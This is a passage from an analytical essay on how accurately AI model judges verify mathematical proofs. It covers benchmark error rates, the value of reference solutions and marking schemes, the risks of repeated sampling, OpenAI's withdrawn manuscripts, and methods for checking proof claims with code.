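A more serious caution is that a verifier's error rates depend on the proofs it checks. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, built ProofBench, which contains 435 model-written proofs of 145 problems from six competitions. Grayzel ran the same three judges on this second data set with the same prompt. The unanimous rule now accepted only 7 of 341 wrong proofs (2%), but it rejected 39 of 94 correct ones (41%). Gemma-4-31B went from the weakest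 single judge to the strongest. The trade-off between precision and recall appeared in both data sets, but a user with a different kind of proof should expect different error rates.

### How certain are the human grades?

All of these figures depend on the human grades being correct. The unanimous rule's verdict differed from the human grade on 121 of the 1,000 proofs, and Grayzel had GPT-5.5 regrade 40 of those without showing it the earlier verdicts.

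GPT-5.5 agreed with the human grade in 22 cases and with the three judges in 18. It agreed with the human grade on 15 of the 25 apparent false acceptances in the sample and on 7 of the 15 apparent false rejections. Its verdicts often depended on a single technical judgment, such as whether a contestant may cite a classical theorem without proving it.

This is weak evidence about the human grades because the regrader was another model, and Grayzel points out that a human label isn't ambiguous merely because a model disagrees with it. Still, the near-even split suggests that many of the 121 cases were close calls.

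The marks support that reading. The judges could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7, so a judge that would otherwise have given a 4 had to give a 1 or a 6, and a 6 was a pass. Of the 45 false acceptances, 32 had a human grade of 4 or 5. The other 13, about one in 24 of all accepted proofs, had a grade of 3 or lower. That figure may be more relevant than one in seven to a reader who can tolerate a repairable gap. For a reader who can't, even one in seven may be too low, because the 265 "right" acceptances can include proofs with minor errors.

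Better evidence on human uncertainty comes from having more than one person mark the same proof. Ma and colleagues did this for 41% of the ProofBench solutions. Their experts had trained together on the marking rules, and their marks were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. That is close agreement on quality, but a one-point difference can still change whether a proof passes, for example if the pass mark is 6 and one expert gives it a 5 and another a 6.

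In *GTBench* (Nader, Aljabea and colleagues, 2026), three experienced university graders used the same reference solutions to judge model answers to 11 graduate-level proof problems in graph theory. Kappa between pairs of graders ranged from 0.48 to 0.83, with an average of 0.68 for answers to a plain prompt and 0.61 when the prompt told the models to reason step by step. Kappa between a grader and the model judge, GPT-4o, ranged from 0.48 to 0.64.

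Comparing Grayzel's kappa of 0.725 with these numbers doesn't show that models now agree with experts better than experts agree with each other. Kappa depends on how many proofs are correct and how many are borderline, and the two sets differ on both. GTBench is also very small, and its judge is an old model. It does show that competent graders with the answer in front of them can disagree about whether a proof passes, so some of the disagreement counted as verifier error in the tables would also appear between two people.

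### What a reference solution contributes

Grayzel's judges could compare each proof with a correct one. A judge without a reference has to work out whether the claimed result is right, which steps are hard and whether a gap can be filled.

Naik and colleagues tested six models without references on three sets of graded olympiad proofs, including IMO-GradingBench and ProofBench. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of wrong proofs rejected. A verifier that rejects everything scores 50%. The models' scores ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B, a small open model, to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

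The small models lagged mostly because they accepted more flawed proofs, by an average of 13 percentage points. Naik and colleagues found that this commonly happened when the judge repeated the faulty reasoning and endorsed it, or when it invented a missing justification and passed the proof as though the author had supplied it. One of their prompts exploited the second tendency by telling the model to try to repair the proof and to reject it if it needed repairs. The wording of the prompt affected large models too. A strict step-by-step prompt pushed false acceptances close to zero for most models, but it also made them reject many correct proofs, and GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell by 27 points as a result.

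In Grayzel's test the best cheap judges did about as well as the frontier models, while in this one the small models scored up to about ten points lower. Grayzel's explanation is that a judge has less to work out when it is given a reference. That is plausible, but the studies also used different models, prompts and pass marks.

Ma and colleagues ran a cleaner test. They kept the proofs and the judge fixed and changed only what the judge was given with each proof: nothing extra, a reference solution, a marking scheme, or both. A marking scheme lists the steps that earn points and the flaws that limit the mark. For one USAMO problem, a proof that completes the pigeonhole step and then stops can earn at most 3 points.

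With OpenAI's o3 as the judge, the average distance from the expert's mark was:

- 1.68 points with neither,
- 1.33 with the reference solution,
- 1.07 with the marking scheme,
- 0.96 with both.

The largest errors without this material were on bad proofs. o3 overrated proofs that the experts had given 0 to 2 points by an average of 1.7 points. Ma and colleagues take this as a sign that a judge without a reference struggles to tell how much progress a proof has made. A reader who doesn't know which parts of a problem are hard can mistake a page of fluent algebra for most of a solution.

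The marking scheme helped more than the reference. For a weaker judge, DeepSeek-R1, the reference alone made almost no difference (2.84 points fell to 2.74). But the human graders had used the same marking schemes, and when Ma and colleagues gave the judge a different scheme for the same problem, its accuracy dropped. Some of the gain must therefore come from awarding points the way the graders did rather than from finding more errors.

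References also seem to help with research-level proofs. In *TCS-BENCH*, Paparas, van Wijland and colleagues (2026) gave a cheap model, Gemini 3.1 Flash, the published proof of each theorem in theoretical computer science. Their verifier accepts a new proof if the model passes it in at least three of four readings. The verifier agreed with experts on over 90% of 100 proofs, half of which were correct. An automatic procedure had tuned the prompt for this task, so the figure may be somewhat too high.

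None of this transfers to a new theorem, which has no reference solution, and Grayzel makes no claim about that case. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide a closer guide in *AdvancedMathBench*. They asked newer models to judge 888 proofs of undergraduate and doctoral-exam problems, given only the problem and the proof. GPT-5.5 accepted 26.7% of the invalid proofs and rejected 21.1% of the valid ones. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 62.1% of the invalid proofs but rejected only 3.6% of the valid ones. A typical user would probably see lower error rates, because Kong and colleagues dropped proofs that were easy to judge and kept plausible ones on which a model gave inconsistent verdicts.

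They also compared each model's explanation with the expert's. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but it both rejected the proof and explained the error correctly in only 55.1% of cases. Many correct rejections were therefore poorly reasoned, a problem that Shao and colleagues tried to train out of DeepSeekMath-V2.

### If few of the submitted proofs are correct

About a third of the proofs on IMO-GradingBench pass, but the share can be much lower when models attempt hard open problems. The following illustrative calculation assumes that the unanimous rule's rates on IMO-GradingBench carry over, though the results on ProofBench show that they may not.

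Suppose a system submits 1,000 proofs, of which 50 are correct. The unanimous rule accepts 77.7% of the 50, or about 39. It also accepts 6.8% of the 950 wrong proofs, or about 65. Only 39 of the 104 accepted proofs, about 37%, are correct, compared with 85.5% on the benchmark.

With the rates from ProofBench (58.5% of correct proofs accepted and 2% of wrong ones), the same calculation gives 60%. When correct proofs are rare, a modest change in the false acceptance rate can change this result a great deal.

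A precision of 37% is too low for anyone to build on an accepted proof, but the filter can still be useful. An expert would have to read 104 proofs instead of 1,000, and would lose about 11 of the 50 correct ones.

### If a generator keeps trying

Many systems write several proofs of the same statement and keep one that passes. Suppose that a generator can't prove a theorem and submits 32 wrong proofs of it. This is again an illustration with the IMO-GradingBench rate, and it assumes that the verifier's errors on the 32 proofs are independent. Each proof fails with probability 1 − 0.068 = 0.932, so the chance that at least one passes is

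1 − 0.932³² ≈ 0.90.

A verifier that catches 93% of wrong proofs would therefore approve a false or unproved theorem nine times out of ten. At the ProofBench rate, the chance would still be about 49%. Anyone who receives an accepted proof should ask how many candidates the system tried.

Independence is a poor assumption because 32 proofs by one model often share the same mistaken idea. In the extreme case, all 32 contain the same error and the verifier accepts or rejects them together, so the chance that at least one passes is only 6.8%. The average number of false acceptances per theorem is still about 2.2 (32 × 0.068), but most theorems get none and a few get 32, whereas with independent errors most get between one and three. Ten accepted proofs that use the same argument are therefore much weaker evidence than ten separate confirmations.

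Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, show the effect of repeated attempts under answer grading, a much weaker check. They gave a small model up to 1,024 attempts at each problem from the 2024 AIME contest. It reached the right final answer at least once on about 58% of the problems, but produced a sound solution on only 26.7%. The share of problems with a right answer kept rising with more attempts, while the share with a sound solution levelled off at around 64 attempts.

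Choosing among many proofs works better with a good grader. Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems and used their best grader, ProofGrader, to pick one per problem. ProofGrader runs o3 five times with a reference solution and a marking scheme, then takes the median mark. Its picks averaged 4.14 out of 7, while the proofs with the highest human marks averaged 4.62. The picks of a grader that answered only "correct" or "incorrect" averaged 2.48, partly because it could not rank the proofs it accepted. The best of 16 proofs can still be wrong, since even the best averaged well below 7.

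Extra votes are less useful when verifiers make the same mistakes. The three judges in Grayzel's test accepted 9.6%, 18.2% and 27.8% of the wrong proofs. If their mistakes were independent, all three would accept the same wrong proof about 0.5% of the time, or about 3 times in 659. They did so 45 times. Many of those proofs were nearly right, so any judge would be prone to accept them.

Running one verifier repeatedly has the same limit. Kong and colleagues trained a verifier that accepted 23% of wrong proofs in a single reading. Requiring eight readings to agree lowered this only to 15%. If the errors had been independent across readings, the verifier would have accepted fewer than one wrong proof in 100,000.

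Varying the prompt helps more than repeating it. Naik and colleagues combined 12 calls to the same model, five with a general grading prompt and seven with prompts for particular tasks, such as checking the conditions of every theorem the proof uses. A proof passed if at least eight calls accepted it. This raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy on ProofBench from 75.5% to 85.2%. Using the best single prompt for all 12 calls did less well.

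Checking a proof with a model from a different family than the one that wrote it may also help. In tests by Ma and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro overrated its own proofs by 1.42 points on average and underrated o3's by 0.09. However, o3 did not favour its own proofs in this way.

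## What prose review misses and what it catches

A verifier's error rate doesn't show which kinds of errors it misses. The errors that readers miss are often in the theorem itself, a cited paper, or the meaning of a word, rather than in the lines they are checking. Others are in a line so routine that nobody works through it.

### Errors that survive a careful reading

A request to prove a statement implies that it is true, and a model may assume so without checking. Suppose a user asks for a proof that whenever a whole number n divides a product ab, it also divides a or b. This is Euclid's lemma when n is prime, but it is false for n = 6, since 6 divides 4 × 3 but divides neither 4 nor 3. A model whose training data includes Euclid's lemma thousands of times can write out the standard proof even though the word "prime" is missing from the request. A verifier that looks for familiar steps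 can miss the same omission and pass the proof.

In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) altered problems from 2025 competitions so that the statements became false, then asked models to solve them. GPT-5, the best model in the test, accepted the false statement 29% of the time. GPT-5 is now old, and the test covered models writing proofs rather than checking them, but a verifier usually receives the same misleading request along with the proof.

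Mathematicians have also claimed proofs of false statements. The Jacobian conjecture, from 1884, is that polynomial maps satisfying a certain condition can always be reversed. Many people claimed to have proved it, including the well-known mathematicians Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner, but each time someone found a subtle error, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, showed that the conjecture is false (Fortune, 2026). Any claimed proof of the general statement must therefore have contained an error, however carefully people had read it. A verifier can guard against accepting such a proof by trying to refute the theorem before reading the proof.

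Errors involving outside results are harder to guard against because they may not be in the text. The misapplied rule about Euler characteristics in Aletheia's proof 7A was visible on the page, but sometimes the cited result is itself new and unchecked. One of OpenAI's October papers is a 62-page proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) point out in *On mass-produced math* that the proof depends on two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed by October 10. Someone could check all 62 pages perfectly and still not know whether the theorem holds. If each of the three papers had a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all three are right would be only 86%.

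A third kind of error is the plausible gap. Kevin Buzzard told Fortune in July that AI could not yet produce a delicate 150-page proof, and the article describes models' tendency to bridge gaps with "plausible-sounding filler". Buzzard's point was out of date by October, when OpenAI released a 199-page paper, with a Lean proof, showing that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Filler is still a problem for readers because it has the same form as a real argument. It mentions the right objects, appeals to the right sort of theorem and ends with the conclusion the proof needs.

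A reader can detect filler by asking which assumption the passage uses. The false proof that √4 is irrational fails this test because it copies the proof about √2 line by line and never uses a property that 2 has and 4 lacks. It therefore can't explain why √4 is rational and √2 isn't. The test takes some effort, and a reader following the general argument will rarely apply it.

When a definition is unfamiliar, a reader may also follow every step of a proof while attaching the wrong meaning to a word. For example, the claim that every compact subset of a space is closed is true if any two distinct points in the space have non-overlapping neighbourhoods, as in the ordinary line and plane, but it is false for topological spaces in general. Some authors include this extra condition in the definition of "compact", so the same sentence can be correct in one paper and wrong in another. Aletheia's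 misreading of "slice filtration" was a mistake of this kind. Sun's agent made the reverse mistake when it rejected a correct proof because it missed that specialists assume their lattices are linear.

The last kind is the local slip, such as a wrong sign or index. Most slips are harmless, and a reader may correct them without noticing. But suppose an argument divides by a + b, where a and b are positive, and the correct expression is a − b. Dividing by a + b is always allowed, but dividing by a − b fails when a and b are equal, and so does everything that depends on that step. A reader who knows where the argument is going can easily see the sign that ought to be there instead of the one on the page.

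### How generously models grade university proofs

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of model judges with experts on university mathematics. The researchers took 272 problems in ten subjects, at late undergraduate and early graduate level, from textbooks and qualifying exams. They reworded the problems so that a model could not simply match a memorised text. Five models attempted every problem, producing more than 1,300 proofs.

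The team recruited 48 experts, each with at least some doctoral coursework, and matched them to problems in their own fields. The experts spent over 1,000 hours grading. Where possible, two experts graded each problem independently and a third settled disagreements. The possible scores were 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 1. A score of 0.25 meant a fundamental failure of logic. The pass mark was 0.9, which meant a complete argument with small lapses in presentation.

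Seven models then graded the same proofs using two marking schemes. One followed the standards of an undergraduate course, expecting textbook definitions and step-by-step derivations. The other, which the human experts also used, allowed steps that a specialist would find trivial but penalised hidden fallacies and circular reasoning. GPT-5.2 Pro drafted both schemes, and the experts revised the drafts to match their own standards.

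Several model judges scored proofs higher than the experts did. On average, the difference was up to 0.18 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.20 for DeepSeek-V3, 0.30 for Qwen 2.5 Max and 0.36 for Llama 4 Maverick. An extra 0.18 is enough to raise a proof from 0.75, a fail, to 0.9, a pass. Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that judges such as Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes reward persuasive language that lacks sound logic.

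An average doesn't show whether a judge overrated many proofs slightly or a few badly. Pass rates are easier to interpret. Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of the proofs, while the experts passed 67.7%. Even if the model passed every proof the experts passed, 22.5% of all the proofs were false acceptances. The experts failed 32.3%, so the model must have accepted at least about 70% of the proofs they failed (22.5/32.3). At that rate, its approval is very weak evidence that a proof is correct.

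A judge's error rate can also depend on the subject. Human graders passed all of Claude Sonnet 4.5's proofs in ordinary differential equations, where many problems follow a standard recipe, but only 27.3% of its proofs in combinatorics, where a proof often has to construct a new object. A judge that approved everything this model wrote would therefore have made no mistakes on differential equations but would have been wrong on nearly three-quarters of the combinatorics proofs. Its record on differential equations would have been a very misleading guide to its reliability on combinatorics.

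These models are all old now, and the human grades depend partly on how strictly this team marked. The newer judges that Kong and colleagues tested still ranged from fairly strict to very lenient, so anyone using a judge should first measure how lenient it is.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts and the sign error

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted its 722 manuscripts to GitHub. They covered 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems the company had given its model. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 and solutions to special cases of another 27%.

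*OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) reports that OpenAI warned in the file introducing the collection that results without a formal proof might contain errors, and that some results had been verified more thoroughly than others. Fewer than half of the papers had Lean proofs. According to *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026), the mathematicians who advised OpenAI described the release as "the beginning, not the completion". OpenAI had already written in February, about its attempts at the First Proof problems, that correctness in such work "is hard to establish without expert review" (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026).

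OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the announcement of the October release, promised a protocol for revising papers and more formal proofs as they became available. It also offered summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results. For results with neither a summary nor a Lean proof, readers had little more than the written argument to check.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on October 7, less than 24 hours after posting them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two other papers relied on. One of the three concerned Weil classes on abelian eightfolds, which are a type of eight-dimensional geometric object. Mathematicians study these classes as a test case for the Hodge conjecture. Few people know this specialised field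 well enough to check the signs from memory.

The withdrawals show that whatever checks OpenAI made before the release missed the error. They don't by themselves show whether a person, a model or a program found it afterwards, so they aren't evidence that prose review caught it.

OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Its changes included repairing proofs, correcting statements, clarifying assumptions and dependencies, and replacing an outdated citation, according to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site. A company spokesperson told reporters that OpenAI would correct errors promptly and withdraw papers it could not fix, and compared this to the way other research manuscripts develop. The comparison is partly fair, since human authors also revise their preprints, and Leech and colleagues call repairs of this sort normal at the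 frontier of mathematics. But OpenAI posted 722 preprints in one day, which human authors don't usually do. A group of professional mathematicians that campaigns against AI in mathematics objected that mathematicians had not asked for this work, and readers outside OpenAI did have to do much of the checking.

### Why three withdrawals are not an error rate

It is tempting to divide 3 by 722 and conclude that about 0.4% of the papers were wrong. Neither number is the right one.

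The count of 3 includes only errors that someone found within a day and that OpenAI could not repair. It leaves out errors that nobody had found yet and any broken proofs among the 14 revised papers. If all 14 had contained a real mathematical error, the count would be 17 papers, or 2.4%, but some of them needed only clearer wording or a new citation. However, all three papers failed because of the same sign error, so they should count as one mistake when estimating how often the model makes an undetected mistake.

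The three failures should be divided by the number of papers that someone had checked well enough to find such an error, not by all 722, because nobody could have read that many carefully in a day. If readers had properly checked 30 papers by then, the failure rate would be 10%. If they had checked 300, it would be 1%. Readers also don't choose papers at random, but tend to start with famous problems or their own specialities, and papers on these may be more or less reliable than the rest.

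The papers aren't independent of one another, because several manuscripts can belong to one result and some depend on others. For example, four other papers in the release cite the 199-page paper on the zeta function. An error in a paper that others rely on can invalidate those papers too. Papers with a Lean proof also passed a different kind of check from papers without one, so a combined rate would describe neither group well.

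TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) notes that the volume of papers doesn't establish their accuracy. A small number of withdrawals doesn't establish it either. To estimate the error rate, experts would have to check a random sample of the papers to a fixed standard and report every failure, including those the authors could repair. The estimate would still be too low, because the experts would accept some flawed proofs.

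### Reported problems in a 940-page proof within eight hours

Models can also review prose proofs very quickly. On November 20, 2026, Ravi Vakil, a Stanford mathematician and president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI and that claimed to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge released the Lean proof of the same hypothesis that day. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, recounts that Vakil had planned to post the draft a year later and that the mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading it for months.

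Torres notes that Vakil updated the announcement about eight hours after posting the draft. By then, several readers had written in about problems they had found in the argument with the help of different AI models.

A person would have to read two pages a minute to get through 940 pages in eight hours, which is too fast to check research mathematics. A model can read that much and point its user to a few suspicious passages, and the user can spend the remaining hours checking them. The reports also came from several people using different models, so it is less likely that one model's misunderstanding produced them all.

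A reported problem can turn out to be repairable or not a problem at all, as the false rejections in Sun's experiment show. Doubts about the draft were also more likely to be right, because most claimed proofs of famous conjectures fail. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist Frank Calegari, who blogs as Persiflage (2026), calls doubt a healthy position toward any such claim. He thought Vakil should not have posted the draft, since doing so implied an endorsement by the society's president.

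In a smaller example, a reader commenting on Persiflage's *OpenAI, updated* (2026) mentioned that Claude Fable 5.1 had criticised one of Calegari's own papers. Calegari replied that one complaint, about an example near a lemma, was "totally valid", and added that people had already found the same error.

### Finding one error and ruling out all errors

Finding an error in a proof is much easier than showing that there are none, which is why the Masullo draft and the OpenAI papers may seem to conflict. Someone who reports an error has to be right about only one place in the proof. The report can be a few lines long, and another reader can confirm it without checking the other 939 pages. Certifying the proof requires being right about every step, and the reviewer has no short piece of evidence to offer, only a statement that the search found no errors.

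A simple calculation shows how large the difference is. Suppose a reader has a 10% chance of noticing any given serious error, independently of the others. If a long draft contains 20 such errors, the chance that the reader finds at least one is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88.

If a proof contains only one serious error, the same reader finds it 10% of the time and passes the proof the other 90%. The reader's skill is the same on both proofs, but it looks very good on the first and very poor on the second.

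As models improve, their wrong proofs will tend to contain fewer errors, and a proof with a single wrong sign is harder to reject than one with twenty gaps. A verifier that reliably rejects proofs with many errors may still miss the only error in a better one.

An error is more likely to be found when more people read the proof. If ten readers each have a 10% chance of finding it, and they miss things independently, at least one will find it 65% of the time. A draft by one author about the most famous problem in mathematics attracts many readers at once, while a typical paper in a batch of 722 may attract none for weeks. Some of the difference between the two cases may come from how much attention each page received.

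Silence is also ambiguous when many people can review a proof. Readers who found problems in Masullo's draft wrote to Vakil, but those whose models found nothing had little reason to write. One confirmed error is still enough to show that a proof has a problem, but when nobody reports an error in a proof, a hundred people may have read it carefully or nobody may have.

### Blind spots that the writer and the checker share

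Masullo's draft also differed from the OpenAI papers in that a person wrote it and models read it. When a model writes a proof and another from the same family checks it, both have learned mathematics through much the same text and training. If the writer has learned a false rule, such as the one about Euler characteristics of infinite complexes, the checker may well have learned it too. Both will then accept a step that uses the rule, and asking the checker to read more carefully won't help.

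A writer that carelessly drops a sign could have got it right on another attempt, and a checker that works through the line has a good chance of catching the error. Repeated checking by one model removes such slips much faster than it removes misconceptions it shares with the writer, so the remaining errors are increasingly ones the model can't detect.

Suppose that a generator has written 200 wrong proofs, 100 with slips and 100 that rest on a misconception its verifier shares. The verifier catches 95% of the slips but only 20% of the misconceptions, so 5 proofs with slips and 80 with misconceptions remain after one reading. A second reading at the same rates catches about 21 of these 85, or 24%, compared with 58% for the first reading. The second reading would probably do worse than that, since the verifier has already accepted the remaining misconceptions once. A verifier from another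 model family that caught 80% of both kinds would catch 68 of the 85. These numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact values.

Evidence is mixed on whether verifiers favour proofs from their own model family. Ma and colleagues saw this bias in Gemini 2.5 Pro but not in o3. Gonzalez and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges favoured the authoritative writing style of the model that had produced an answer. This problem differs slightly from a shared misconception, such as a false belief about infinite complexes, because rewriting the proof in plainer words might reduce a bias toward style but wouldn't correct the misconception.

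Using a reviewer model from another developer reduces the overlap in errors but doesn't eliminate it. Different companies train on many of the same textbooks and papers, and the judges in Grayzel's test shared many errors although they came from three developers. Human referees also share blind spots, because they learn from the same books and may all rely on a "well-known" lemma that none of them has checked. A calculation or a formal proof is less prone to this problem, because a wrong sign gives a wrong value however natural it looks to the reader.

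## Testing the claims in a proof by running code

In 2023 Zhou and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to check its own answers to contest problems by writing and running code. AI systems that do mathematics now run code routinely. *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (2026) describes a research run on what one component of language models can compute. The run made 387 command-line calls, 153 of which started Python.

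A code check can test only the claims that a program can evaluate, and a badly written test can pass a false claim.

### Writing the test

The tester first marks every claim in the proof that a program could evaluate. These include identities, inequalities between explicit expressions, counts, formulas for the nth term of a sequence, and claims that a particular object has some property. The tester should then write each test from the statement of the claim, without reusing the proof's calculation.

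In an old puzzle, every pair of n points on a circle is joined by a straight line, and no three lines meet at one point inside. For n = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the lines cut the disc into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions. Suppose a model writes a proof that each new point doubles the number of regions, which gives the formula 2ⁿ⁻¹.

One possible test starts at 1, doubles the number at each step and compares the result with 2ⁿ⁻¹. It passes for every n because it assumes the doubling claimed in the proof. Another test places the points, works out where the lines cross and counts the regions. At n = 6 it finds 31 regions, but the formula gives 32.

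The second program needs exact arithmetic because it checks whether three lines meet at a single point. Ordinary computer decimals, called floating-point numbers, keep only about 16 digits, and rounding can make one triple crossing look like three separate crossings, or the reverse. Exact fractions avoid this problem, and the circle of radius 1 has plenty of points with fractional coordinates, such as (3/5, 4/5).

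The tester should also look for trouble at the edges of the claim. If the six points form a regular hexagon, the three long diagonals meet at the centre and the count drops to 30. Random points would almost never produce this case. It shows that the condition about three lines matters, so a correct proof must use it somewhere. Other edges worth trying are zero, one, the empty set, equal variables and any value that makes a denominator vanish. (Such values can also expose a mistranslated Lean statement.)

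Sometimes you can tell from the formula which values to test first. With Euler's n² + n + 41, the earlier example, a loop that starts at 0 finds forty primes before it reaches a composite value. Someone who notices the constant 41 would first try n = 41, where every term is a multiple of 41, and then n = 40, where n² + n = 40 × 41, so the total is again divisible by 41.

Finally, the tester keeps the program with its output so that others can rerun it. *The Deterministic Hare Core Is Nonempty for Nine-Seat Approval Elections* (2026) is a good model. Its theorem is that when voters approve as many candidates as they like and nine candidates win, the winners can always be chosen so that no group of voters would all prefer a smaller set of the size that the group's own size entitles it to. Part of the proof is a finite computation, and the paper lists what a reader has to trust: the mathematical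 argument, Python's exact integers and fractions, three data files and five checking programs.

The optimisation software that helped to find the data isn't on the list. The checking programs rebuild the inequalities from the mathematical definitions and test the stored numbers against them, so it doesn't matter how the numbers were found. The programs make no floating-point comparisons. They also stop if Python is running in a mode that skips assertions, since a failed check could then go unnoticed. The package doesn't rerun the separate computation behind an earlier theorem that the proof relies on, a limit the paper states.

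### Counterexamples and complete searches

One confirmed counterexample refutes a universal claim. To confirm it, someone has to check that the example satisfies every hypothesis and recompute the failure exactly. The formula 2ⁿ⁻¹ gives 32 regions at n = 6, but the correct count is 31, so the formula is wrong whatever the proof looks like.

Even a counterexample to a famous conjecture can be easy to check. In July, Alpöge and Claude refuted the Jacobian conjecture with a polynomial map. A program can check the counterexample by expanding the map's Jacobian determinant to confirm that it is a nonzero constant, then evaluating the map at two different points to confirm that the outputs are the same. Finding the counterexample was hard, but these checks don't depend on how it was found.

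The tester should be clear about what has failed. If the false claim is a lemma, the theorem may still be true, and the author may be able to repair the proof with a weaker lemma.

Smaller counterexamples are easier to confirm. For the paper on language-model components, a separate search with Python and exact solvers reduced a 128-bit construction to a ten-bit one. A program can try all 1,024 settings of ten bits in an instant, but 128 bits have about 3.4 × 10³⁸ settings, too many to try one by one.

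A program can also prove a claim by checking every case. This works even for some claims about infinitely many numbers, if an argument first reduces them to a finite list of cases. The proof that √2 is not a fraction uses the rule that a is even whenever a² is even. Whether a² is even depends only on the remainder when a is divided by 2, so two cases cover all whole numbers, and the rule holds in both. The false proof about √4 uses the rule that a is divisible by 4 whenever a² is divisible by 4. There are four possible remainders when a is divided by 4, and the rule fails when the remainder is 2.

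The result is reliable only if both the program and the reduction are correct. If someone left remainder 2 off the list of cases, the program would check every case on the list and report success without testing the missing one. The reduction is usually ordinary mathematics, so a person or a verifier agent has to read it as carefully as any other step.

### Comparing two formulas

Many steps in a proof assert that two expressions are equal. Computer algebra software, such as the Python library SymPy, can often check this by subtracting one expression from the other and simplifying the result. For polynomials, this method always works in principle, because a polynomial has only one fully expanded form. If the difference expands to zero, the two expressions are equal for all values of their variables.

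When an identity involves functions such as sine and absolute value, the software may fail to simplify the difference between the two sides to zero even if the identity is true. No algorithm can decide every case of this kind. A difference that does not simplify to zero is therefore not a counterexample, and the tester should look for a specific value at which the two sides differ.

Expanding a polynomial can also take too long, for example if it comes from a large determinant in many variables. The tester can then substitute random numbers into both sides. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma limits the risk of being fooled. Let P be a polynomial of total degree d that is not identically zero, and choose a value for each variable independently and uniformly from a finite set S of numbers. Then

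probability that P equals 0 at the chosen values ≤ d/|S|,

where |S| is the number of elements in S. With one variable the reason is simple. A nonzero polynomial of degree d has at most d roots, so at most d of the values in S can make it zero.

To test an identity, let P be the difference between its two sides. Suppose P has degree 20 and the program draws each value from a set of a million whole numbers. If the identity is false, it passes one trial with probability at most 20/1,000,000, or 1 in 50,000. It passes five independent trials with probability at most

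(1/50,000)⁵ = 3.2 × 10⁻²⁴.

A bug in the program is far more likely than that, so after a few trials it is better to write a second program than to rerun the first.

The bound requires exact arithmetic, a correct upper limit on the degree and randomly chosen values. The false identity (a + b)² = a² + b² holds whenever a or b is 0, so a tester who picked convenient values might see it pass every time. Polynomials in one variable can be tested without randomness. If both sides have degree at most 20, agreement at any 21 different values proves the identity.

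### Samples of an infinite claim

Random testing works for polynomial identities because a theorem limits how many values can satisfy a false one. Most claims about whole numbers have no such limit. For example, the claim that n¹⁷ + 9 and (n + 1)¹⁷ + 9 never share a factor greater than 1 is false, but the first positive n that breaks it has 52 digits. A computer that tested a billion values a second, starting from n = 1, would need more than 10³⁵ years to reach it.

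Algebra finds the exception much faster. The method is easier to see with the smaller pair n² + 1 and (n + 1)² + 1. Any number that divides both also divides their difference, 2n + 1. It therefore divides

4(n² + 1) − (2n − 1)(2n + 1) = 5,

whatever n is. The only possible shared factor is 5, and it first appears at n = 2, where the two values are 5 and 10. For the 17th powers, computer algebra software can carry out the same elimination. The result is one very large fixed number that every shared factor must divide, so only the prime factors of that number remain to be tried.

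A claim that passes on samples is more likely to be true than it was before testing, because many false claims fail early. How much more likely depends on whether the samples could have exposed a failure. Euler's formula n² + n + 41 gives primes for all forty values from n = 0 to n = 39. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the formula always gives primes, because its structure guarantees a failure at n = 40, where it equals 41².

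Testing a theorem is also different from testing its proof. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to prove formulas for constants such as π. Anyone could check the formulas numerically, and eight of the ten already had unpublished proofs. On those eight questions, only 6% of the submissions whose code relied on numerical checks had a correct written proof, compared with 52% of those whose code relied on symbolic algebra. Entrants chose their own tools, so the gap may reflect differences between the entrants rather than the tools. Even so, agreement to many decimal places only supports the formula, which was hardly in doubt, and does not show that the argument for it is sound.

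Sorani and colleagues place evidence on a "trust spectrum", with numerical checks at the weak end, computer algebra in the middle and Lean at the strong end. This is a useful rough guide, but it ranks tools, and the same tool can give strong or weak evidence. A Python search that covers every case can prove a claim that checking three examples with computer algebra would leave unproved.

### Tests that pass for the wrong reason

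Rounding can make a true claim fail a test or a false claim pass one. In Python, the test 0.1 + 0.2 == 0.3 fails even though the equation is true, and a careless tester could mistake this for a counterexample. The false claim that e^(π√163) is a whole number passes when tested with standard floating-point numbers. The exact value is 262,537,412,640,768,743.99999999999925…, but floating-point numbers of this size are 32 apart, so the computer can store only whole numbers there.

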